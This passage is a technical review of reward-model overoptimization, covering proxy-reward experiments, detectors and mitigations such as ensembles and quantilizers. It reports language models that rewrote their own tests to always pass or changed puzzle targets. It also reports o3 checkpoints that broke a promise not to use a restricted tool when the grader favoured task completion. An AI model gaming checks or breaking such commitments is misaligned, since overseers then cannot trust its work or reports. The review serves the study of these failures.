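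This error probably makes the results look too optimistic. The proxy and gold models had the same architecture, and Gao and colleagues note that the two models' scores may be substantially correlated. If both overrate the same kind of bad answer, the gold score keeps rising after people would already see a decline. This probably happened in the story-writing experiments, where the gold judge gave high ratings to a policy that had learned to begin 94% of its stories with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger language model compare stories from the two kinds of training, the side with the higher gold ratings won only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance.

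A reward model that imitated human judges perfectly would still score some wrong answers highly, because people sometimes pick answers that merely look right. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. An experiment that treats the judges' choices as the truth can't detect this kind of failure.

Finally, the policies in the original experiments were too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues expect that more capable systems may learn to do so, possibly with abrupt phase changes, and that the smooth curves from these experiments could then break down. They therefore advise caution in extrapolating the results.

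## Experiments with agents of increasing capability

Gao and colleagues had some reason to expect abrupt changes in more capable systems. Earlier that year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had kept each proxy fixed and made the agent more capable. In several cases the true reward dropped sharply between one network size and the next.

The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulators: road traffic, a COVID epidemic in a population based on Austin, Texas, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote a formula for the true reward in each simulator and made nine proxies in total that differ from these true rewards. The formulas let them compute the true reward for any behaviour, however strange, without a gold reward model.

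| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
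| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The number of parameters varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the drop was a phase transition.

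In two of the five cases, it is debatable whether the outcome got worse. Larger networks kept the diabetic patient safer but used more insulin, and the true reward counted only money. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Many patients would surely choose the more expensive treatment. In the epidemic, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included the political backlash against imposing rules before people see many infections.

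Pan and colleagues also raised capability in three other ways. In Riverraid, they trained agents for longer on a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, and the true reward first rose and then fell. A proxy with the same flaw had caused no trouble as networks grew, so a proxy that withstands one kind of added capability may still fail under another. In the traffic simulator, letting cars choose their acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, increasing random testing for infection, which gives the agent better information, lowered it slightly. Overoptimization should raise the proxy score, which hardly changed in either of these last two cases, so they are weak evidence of it.

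### Cars that stop merging

The main example of a phase transition involves cars joining a highway from an on-ramp. A standard model of human drivers controls most of the cars. The trained network controls the acceleration of the others, and its only inputs are the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars just ahead of and behind them. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars.

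When a small network controls the merging cars, they join the highway, the cars already there slow down a little to make room, and everybody gets through. A large network stops its cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic no longer has to slow down. Most of the cars are on the highway, so the average speed rises, but the average commute gets longer because the people on the ramp are stuck.

Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 2 kilometres to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second and take 100 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and take 80 seconds, but it is still there when the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds. Stopping therefore raises the average speed from 20 to 23.8 metres per second, but it also lengthens the average commute from 100 seconds to at least 124.

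Average speed is a good proxy for commute time when all the cars travel at similar speeds. But travel time is distance divided by speed, so as one of the 21 cars slows from 20 metres per second towards zero, the average speed falls by only about 1 metre per second while the average commute time grows without limit. The error is small in ordinary traffic but huge when a car almost stops, which fits the form of extremal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency.

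Pan and colleagues checked whether the proxies that failed were bad from the start. They took two versions of each agent, one from the first 1% of training and the one with the highest proxy score, ran each version 30 times, and correlated the proxy and true rewards across the runs. The correlation was mostly positive and often high, though somewhat lower for the trained version. The true reward still fell as networks grew. The highway case was the only pair of rewards with a negative correlation, so it is a poor example of a proxy that looks reliable until the agent becomes stronger. A designer who could measure commute times in a few dozen runs would probably have noticed a problem.

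In the other cases, the positive correlation offered little protection, because a larger network may do something that the smaller one never did in its 30 runs. Luck can also produce a correlation, since an epidemic that happens to start slowly improves both rewards whatever the agent does.

### Detecting bad policies without the true reward

In practice the true reward may be unavailable, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could flag bad policies without it. The program receives a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network whose behaviour people have checked, and measures how far an unknown policy's actions differ from the trusted policy's in the same situations. The researchers tried three versions of the program with different measures of distance.

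The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more anomalous than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | Problematic and acceptable policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 7 and 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured in one place | 9 and 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
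| Highway merge, speed instead of commute | 7 and 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 and 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 and 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On every task, at least one detector scored above 70%, but which one varied, and an operator without the true reward wouldn't know which to trust. A policy's distance from a trusted policy is also an ambiguous signal, because a better policy would differ from the trusted one too.

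These percentages are very rough. In the COVID task, six problematic and seven acceptable policies make only 42 pairs, so 45.2% means the detector ranked 19 of them correctly. Two of the traffic tasks had only three acceptable policies. The results show that these simple detectors are unreliable, but they are weak evidence of how well a good detector could do.

### How sudden the transitions were

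Pan and colleagues call a change a phase transition when the agent starts behaving in a qualitatively different way and the true reward drops sharply. How sharp a drop looks depends on how closely spaced the network sizes were. The detector tasks contain between 10 and 23 policies each. If that many sizes were evenly spaced over the whole range, neighbouring networks would differ in size by a factor of between about 1.2 and 2.8. At the larger spacing, a gradual decline could fall between two neighbouring sizes and look sharp. The detector tasks also leave out every policy that the researcher who labelled them found ambiguous, and these are the most likely to lie in the middle of a transition.

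Sparse sampling weakens the claim that the true reward drops suddenly, but the practical problem remains. Developers often make a new model several times larger than the last one, so they get no warning of a decline within one such step.

Another objection is that a smooth change can look sudden because of how people score it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. Suppose a task counts as solved only if all ten of its steps are right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of such tasks. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The model's skill at single steps may have improved steadily while the all-or-nothing score made the improvement look sudden.

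This objection is weaker against the traffic results, because average commute time has no pass/fail threshold. Waiting on the ramp is also a different kind of behaviour from merging slowly. However, a network could stop its cars in only some runs, and the share of runs in which it does so might rise gradually with network size, even if each run looks clear-cut.

An agent's behaviour can change abruptly even if its ability grows smoothly. Suppose that merging and stopping both earn more proxy reward as networks grow, but the reward for stopping starts lower and grows faster. An agent that always picks the option with more proxy reward will switch to stopping at the size where the two are equal. The true reward then changes abruptly, but the proxy reward only starts rising faster, because both options earn the same amount of it at that size.

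But Pan and colleagues report that the proxy reward also rose rapidly at the thresholds. This suggests the smaller networks were missing an option that would have earned them more proxy reward. In the highway case, stopping a car takes hardly any computation, so the small networks could probably have done it but didn't discover it in training. If so, the threshold depends on luck and the training method as well as network size. Several training runs at each size would then show that the share of agents that discover the trick grows with size, with no fixed boundary.

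The smooth curves for reward models are compatible with such jumps, because each curve averages results over many questions and can hide jumps on individual ones. A traffic network handles one kind of situation, so a change in its behavior is not averaged out.

### Language models that can edit their own tests

With language models, researchers can count how often a bad behaviour occurs as training proceeds. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task for this purpose in *Countdown-Code*. The model has to combine given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to reach a target. It receives two short program files, one containing the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other containing the test that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both files.

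The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the answer is correct for the original numbers and target. Training uses the proxy and a small reward for correct formatting, but never the true reward. An answer is a hack if it earns the proxy reward without the true one.

In one example the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target is 57. One trained model wrote that it could find no valid solution and replaced the test with code that always returns "True". Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach. The puzzle does have a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10, but the setting makes hacking easy. The instructions ask for both files back and say that only a passing test earns a reward, and they don't forbid changing the test.

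Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six improved at the arithmetic. In those two, hacking rose sharply at about the time the true reward stopped improving. This resembles the mathematical models in which an optimizer makes progress on the true goal until it reaches a limit, and can then raise the proxy only by doing worse on the goal.

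Developers often fine-tune a model on worked answers from a stronger model before they begin reinforcement learning. The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) passed only because o4-mini had cheated, which it occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but several began to do so within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to hack without the fine-tuning, reached hacking rates of 80–90% during training, and their true reward fell as they stopped solving puzzles properly. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

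A control run provides the best evidence that the cheating answers caused the hacking. The researchers removed those answers, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward rose to about 0.78.

They also fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking began earlier when the data contained more hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time in all three cases. The two Qwen models ended at 19% and 40% with 5% hacks in the data, and at 45–52% with 10% or 20%. For Llama-3.2-3B, 100 hacks among 2,000 answers had a much larger effect than the roughly 190 among 15,599, so the proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number.

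The data also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target.

Some of this behaviour carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per task and hid the rest. A language model then judged which of the programs that passed the visible tests were hacks, such as those that stored the expected outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share judged to be hacks rose from 3% before training to 38% at the end. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after reinforcement learning. Neither model had practised storing outputs in the number puzzles, so they had apparently learned something more general than one trick. On harder problems from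 LeetCode, the highest rate was 14%.

### How a rare habit spreads

The covariance rule for reweighting helps explain how a habit in 1% of the data can take over. Replacing the goal score in that rule with a trait, such as whether an answer cheats, gives the rate at which the trait spreads. Biologists use a more general version, the Price equation, to describe natural selection. If a share h of answers has the trait, its rate of change is

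h(1 − h) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

In an invented example, honest work earns the proxy reward 60% of the time and cheating always earns it. The model cheats on one answer in a thousand at first, and training shifts it between the two methods according to their average rewards.

| Optimization strength | Answers that cheat | Proxy score | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
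| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 29% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 75% | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The odds of cheating grow by the same factor, 7.4, from each row to the next, even though the goal score seems to collapse somewhere after strength 10. The failure looks sudden only to someone who watches the average score without counting rare cheats.

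If 1% of answers cheated at first, everything in the table would happen about 6 units earlier, with the same final result. That matches Llama-3.2-3B, for which more hacks in the data only sped things up. It doesn't explain the lasting differences in the Qwen models.

Training can make a trait more common even when the reward doesn't count it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very small artificial policy, then extends the work to small language models. The reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action. During training, a trait that tends to accompany high quality becomes more common, and one that tends to accompany low quality becomes rarer.

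Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) develops a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will score highly and does that.

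A variation on the cheating example shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose a narrow trick works on one type of task and starts out 1,000 times as common as reward seeking, which works on every type. Each gains one unit of log-odds per unit of training on tasks where it works. After 10 units of training on only the first type, the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the 10 units instead cover ten types equally, the trick gains 1 unit and reward seeking gains 10, which makes reward seeking about 8 times as common as the trick.

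*Physics of RL* presents another toy mathematical model, which leads to a similar hypothesis. In it, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even if such reasoning is very unlikely at first. These arguments assume that reward seeking earns about as much reward as the narrow tricks do. Working out what a grader will reward takes effort and can go wrong, so an agent that is bad at it may gain little.

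### Later checkpoints of o3

A reward seeker is hard to recognize because it behaves just like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They studied checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from one reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training.

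For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned two copies on invented articles, textbooks and similar documents. The first copy's documents stated, for example, that graders reward one way of writing loops in a program while users prefer another, and the second copy's documents stated the reverse. The grader gap is the rate at which the first copy uses the loop style that its documents said graders reward, minus the second copy's rate for the same style. A large gap means the model follows the graders' preference over the users'. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well, because a capable model may not treat the statement as true or may recognize a test.

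The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from the early to the late checkpoints, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer's leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed relatively little. The rise was therefore not just a result of later checkpoints becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described.

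In another test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without that tool. Højmark and colleagues wrote the documents to say either that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task completed.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Grader gap |
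|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it read any of the documents. Perhaps it already assumed that graders reward completion, so the documents added no new information.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes checks on the method. They tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average grader gap on one coding habit was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. They also trained three models, each to please a different authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured.

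These results are about a learned goal, not a flawed reward model. The reward may have been accurate on every training task and still have produced a model whose goal is the grader's approval. The trend across checkpoints looks gradual, but developers would need a special test to notice it, because ordinary tests reward the same behaviour as the grader. The experiment doesn't show whether the later checkpoints served users worse in ordinary work.

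The trend may also be specific to certain models or training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

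### What changed besides optimization strength

A clean test of the distribution-shift argument should increase only the strength of optimization, but most of these comparisons changed something else too.

| Comparison | What varied | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, training steps | Strength | Nothing |
| Pan and colleagues, network size | Capability | How well training finds new behaviours |
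| Pan and colleagues, action precision and infection testing | The agent's options or information | The task itself |
| Khalifa and colleagues, steps within one run | Strength | Nothing |
| Khalifa and colleagues, different models | Size and model family | Earlier training and fine-tuning method |
| Khalifa and colleagues, share of hacks in the data | Data | Nothing; strength stayed the same |
| Højmark and colleagues, checkpoints | Amount of reinforcement learning | Possibly the mix of tasks |
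| Prediction by van der Weij and colleagues | Variety of tasks | Nothing; computation stays the same |

In Countdown-Code, the comparison between models is especially hard to interpret because size and training method changed together. Khalifa and colleagues updated all the weights of the four smaller models but used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, for the four larger ones. After fine-tuning on the same contaminated data, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had the highest hacking rates, but the difference may not be due to capability. Without the contaminated data, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to hack and its 7-billion-parameter counterpart did not.

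## Interventions that should move the turning point

If a proxy fails because the optimizer has moved beyond the answers that people judged, then collecting judgements of answers from the new region should postpone the failure. If the proxy fails because of plain noise, more judgements would still help, because errors average out, but it would matter little which region they came from. Most remedies that developers have tried change both the amount of data and the region it comes from, so the few experiments that change only one are the most informative.

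### More comparisons

The simplest remedy is to collect more comparisons of the base policy's answers. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance. The reward models were limited by a lack of information rather than training time, since making four passes through the same data instead of one did not improve the gold score, but a single pass through four times as much data improved it considerably.

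Aouad and colleagues derived a rule for how much more data should help. Their model has a large pool of possible answers, whose true quality varies independently and normally with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any given question, each answer is admissible with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers from the pool, chosen without knowing their quality or the question. A policy uses these comparisons to pick an admissible answer, and may move at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about quality. Its average gain is then at most

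σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives the two limits separately:

1. The limit σ√(2K) is the one given earlier, the lowest value of K/t + tσ²/2. It holds because a policy within K nats can't raise the average of any quantity f above K plus the logarithm of the base policy's average of exp(f). Here f is t times an answer's quality above μ, and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and all other answers still have expected quality μ. The policy therefore can't beat a rule that knows the true quality of every compared answer and picks the best admissible one, or takes μ if that is better. Let Z be that rule's gain. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × quality above μ) over the admissible compared answers. There are at most 2pM of these on average, so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives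 the same expression as in the first part, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

The two limits are equal at K = log(1 + 2pM), and optimizing beyond that point can't raise the bound. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this K by at most 2.3 nats. In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows like log n, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

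Larger gains are much more expensive. If the gain is proportional to √log M, doubling it requires four times the logarithm, which means raising M to the fourth power. A developer with 600 comparisons would need 130 billion. Even a 10% improvement on what 300,000 comparisons deliver would take about 4.2 million. (Strictly, the fourth power applies to 1 + 2pM, so the cost is lower if p is small.)

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies in their replication on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The formula a + b√log M explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the labels had no noise, and about 95–96% when they were noisy. A straight line in M explained only about half.

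The fit is less decisive than these percentages suggest. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, and slightly better with noisy labels. The free constant *a* also means the data support the shape of the curve but not the exact increase in M needed to double the gain. The researchers fitted only the height of the peak, so this fit doesn't test the prediction that its position shifts by 2.3 nats per tenfold increase in data.

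The √log M law fits plain noise and extrapolation equally well. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons. An answer that nobody compared therefore gets the average score μ, and the true score, on average, never falls below the proxy's prediction. Extra optimization stops helping but does no harm, because this proxy doesn't extrapolate. The law describes how much information the comparisons contain, so it can't by itself explain why the gold score falls.

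The experiment can't separate the two explanations either, because adding data from the base policy also adds rare answers. The largest training set had 600,000 answers, of which about 73 would rank in the top 1 in 8,192 for their question, while the smallest had 1,200 answers and most likely none that extreme.

### What retraining in rounds should gain

A developer can instead stop partway through training, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, fit a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, one uninterrupted run gives a gold score of d(α − β log d). Now divide the distance into k rounds of length d/k. Each round gains

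(d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)),

and the k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k and leaves the α term unchanged. On Gao and colleagues' interpretation, this means retraining reduces extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

By this formula, k rounds move the turning point to k times the original distance, which is k² times the original KL divergence, and make the peak k times as high. If α/β is 2, for example, a single run peaks at 7.4 nats and four rounds peak at 118 nats.

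The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as reliable around the current policy as the first one was around the base policy. It also assumes that distances add up across rounds, which is plausible because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The formula must also fail for very short rounds, because it implies that retraining often enough would raise the gold score without limit.

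### Experiments with repeated retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small chatbot, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each round they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions and trained a new proxy. They varied which comparisons the proxy learned from and where the next policy started.

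The most informative version used only the newest comparisons and restarted from the base policy each round. Its last proxy was trained on as many comparisons as the first, so the only change was where those comparisons were drawn from. The policy trained against the first proxy had negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats, while the fourth-round policy's scores stayed positive. Noise alone wouldn't explain this difference, so the result favours the extrapolation account, although it comes from only four training runs with different random seeds.

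A second measurement supports the same account. Wolf and colleagues compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores during training. In every round, the mismatch shrank as the policy's answers came to resemble those in the comparison data, then grew again as the answers moved beyond that data.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the pooled version had four times as much data as the others, so its advantage could come from less noise, better coverage or both. Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

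The procedure that Gao and colleagues analysed, in which each round continues from the previous policy, did worst. These policies overoptimized in the second round and did not recover in the third or fourth, when their average gold score stayed at or below zero. Their answers had become less varied, which left the next round less to select from. This result contradicts the assumption that α and β stay constant, but it isn't a fair test of the formula, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, long enough to overoptimize, whereas the derivation divides one run into short segments. A developer who wants the predicted benefit would have to retrain the reward model before the gold score falls.

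### Reweighting old comparisons

New judgements cost money, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get the benefit from the old ones. They refit the reward model to the original comparisons, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

[π(winner) × π(loser)] / [π_base(winner) × π_base(loser)].

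Reweighting helps only if the reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because the weights then determine where it is accurate. This is the situation in model insufficiency, where a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve needs refitting further along. Given enough data, a model that can fit the truth perfectly would converge on it under any weights. If the only problem were noisy labels, reweighting should make matters worse, because it concentrates the fit on fewer comparisons.

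In a two-dimensional example, Ackermann and colleagues used a reward model with only four hidden units. Optimizing against the original model improved the true score at first and then reduced it. After they refitted the model twice to the same comparisons, the policy came close to the best possible result. This is clean evidence for extrapolation error, since neither the data nor the labels changed, but it comes from a toy problem with a deliberately weak reward model.

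The language model results look similar, but the main cause is a change to the KL penalty rather than refitting the reward model. On a summarization task, ordinary reinforcement learning won 59.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, as judged by the gold model. Refitting once raised this to 68.6%, and refitting twice to 71.7%. But each refit also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, and doing this with the original reward model already reached 67.5%. These figures come from one random seed, so the 1.1-point advantage of refitting once over moving the reference point alone could easily be chance.

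The reweighting in these runs was also very weak. To limit variance, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times as likely counted only about 1.4% more. Stronger weights, with powers up to 0.03, did no better. The experiment therefore shows that letting a policy move further in stages can help, but it provides little evidence about whether the reward model's location was the problem.

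### When fresh samples are not enough

In video generation, the failure is faster and easier to see. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator against a reward model that scores the generator's internal representation of a video before it is turned into images. With a fixed reward model and no other restraint, the videos began to blur at around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. A version that also kept training on real videos declined more slowly. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a standard score for motion fell from 68 to 28.

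In that slower run, generated videos clustered in a narrow region of the reward model's features. By step 500 the reward model scored them at 0.75 on average, compared with 0.55 for real videos. Independent noise would not move the generator toward one particular region, so the clustering is direct evidence of the shift that the extrapolation account describes.

Retraining the reward model on the generator's current output did not prevent quality from falling. In one such run, the average of six quality scores fell from 82.0 at step 350 to 71.9 at step 450. At a lower learning rate, it fell from 83.6 at step 300 to 73.4 at step 750. The full method, CoRe, stops rewarding a generated video once it scores as highly as a matched real one, and pulls the generator's features towards those of preferred real videos. CoRe reached 84.1 at step 600, compared with 81.4 for the original generator.

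These extra restraints limit how hard the generator optimizes, so CoRe's success doesn't come from fresh data alone. The fresh data were also of limited value because nobody judged the generated videos. The reward model learned to rank each one below a preferred real video, so it learned that the generator's output is worse but not which generated videos are better than others. Most of the increase in CoRe's average comes from added motion, while image quality and subject consistency fell. Wang and colleagues raise a more general concern that an evaluator and policy updated together may settle into a less visible form of reward hacking.

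### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

If fresh judgements are unavailable, a developer can lower the scores of answers on which the proxy is unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model and describes penalties of this kind. These penalties require an estimate of how reliable each score is. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution*, described earlier, bases that estimate on how unusual an answer looks, while an ensemble bases it on disagreement between several reward models.

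In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose all five models give a familiar answer a score of 3, and give an unfamiliar one scores of 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The unfamiliar answer has the higher mean, 3.6 compared with 3. But its lowest score is 1, and its penalized score with λ = 0.5 is 0.7, so it ranks below the familiar answer under both pessimistic rules.

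Coste and colleagues found no overoptimization with either pessimistic rule under best-of-n up to n = 12,500. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest without visibly reducing performance, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The benefit remained with larger reward models or more data.

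With noisy labels, averaging the five models' scores still led to overoptimization in best-of-n, while the pessimistic rules did not. If the models had disagreed equally about every answer, the pessimistic rules would have lowered all scores by about the same amount and left the ranking almost unchanged. The models must therefore have disagreed more about the bad answers that optimization finds. Extrapolation would cause this, since models with different starting values diverge most where the data don't constrain them. But so would noise that is larger for mediocre answers, as in the example from Kwa and colleagues, so the result doesn't show whether extrapolation or noise was responsible.

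An ensemble can't detect errors that all its members make. Each model's error on an answer can be written as B + e, where B is common to all five models and e is specific to that model. If the individual errors are independent and normal, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of e by a factor of 2.2, and taking the lowest score subtracts about 1.2 standard deviations on average, but neither changes B. For example, five models trained on comparisons in which the longer answer always won would all overrate an absurdly long answer. Models with the same pretrained network and training data probably share many such errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about panels of language models used as judges, which can all prefer verbose answers or familiar phrases.

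Ensembles are best at removing errors due to chance in training. These errors may be large or small in unfamiliar regions. Ensembles help least with the purest form of extremal Goodhart, in which every model that fits the data extrapolates the same wrong rule.

### Quantilizers

The remaining option is to leave the proxy as it is and limit how much optimization can favour any single outcome. Jessica Taylor proposed one such method, the quantilizer, in 2016. It ranks the outcomes of a trusted base policy by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy.

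No outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm that is never negative, this gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base policy.

If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 attempts. This bound holds for any proxy and any kind of harm, so the designer doesn't have to know where the proxy fails. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, but the quantilizer achieves the highest average proxy score of all policies that obey the same limit on probabilities.

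A KL limit gives weaker protection than a quantilizer, because it allows a large increase in the probability of a rare outcome. Goal B, from the argument about distribution shift, drops by 20 points when the proxy x exceeds 4. The table shows the difference for this goal by comparing a quantilizer with exponential reweighting at the same KL divergence, which is −log q for a quantilizer.

| Fraction kept | KL divergence in nats | Outcomes above 4, quantilizer | Gain in goal B, quantilizer | Gain in goal B, reweighting |
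|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.03% | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.3% | 2.60 | −0.31 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3% | 2.73 | −4.05 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 32% | −2.37 | −8.00 |

The quantilizer still has a turning point, but it comes later and at a higher goal score. For goal A, where a small error runs through the whole range, the choice of method hardly matters, with gains of 1.89 and 1.88 at 4.6 nats. Comparing the two methods on a real reward model at equal KL divergence could therefore help show whether the model's errors are concentrated in rare answers or spread over common ones.

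In exchange for the guarantee, a quantilizer can't do much better than the best things its base policy already does. With q = 1%, an excellent plan that the base policy would produce once in a million attempts comes up at most once in 10,000 attempts. Lowering q makes such plans more likely but weakens the bound on harm by the same factor.

The guarantee also offers little protection if the base policy often produces the bad outcome. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, the base policy produces a worthless one half the time, and that output gets the highest proxy score. A quantilizer that keeps the top half would produce only that output, and the average true score would fall from 0.31 to zero. Ordinary testing of the base policy would reveal this proxy error because the output is so common.

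The bound is harder to maintain on long tasks because it applies to whole sequences of actions. An agent that instead quantilizes each step with q = 1% can make a particular ten-step sequence up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. To keep the original guarantee, the agent has to rank complete plans, which requires a base policy that already produces a usable plan fairly often.

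## Cases from released and frontier models

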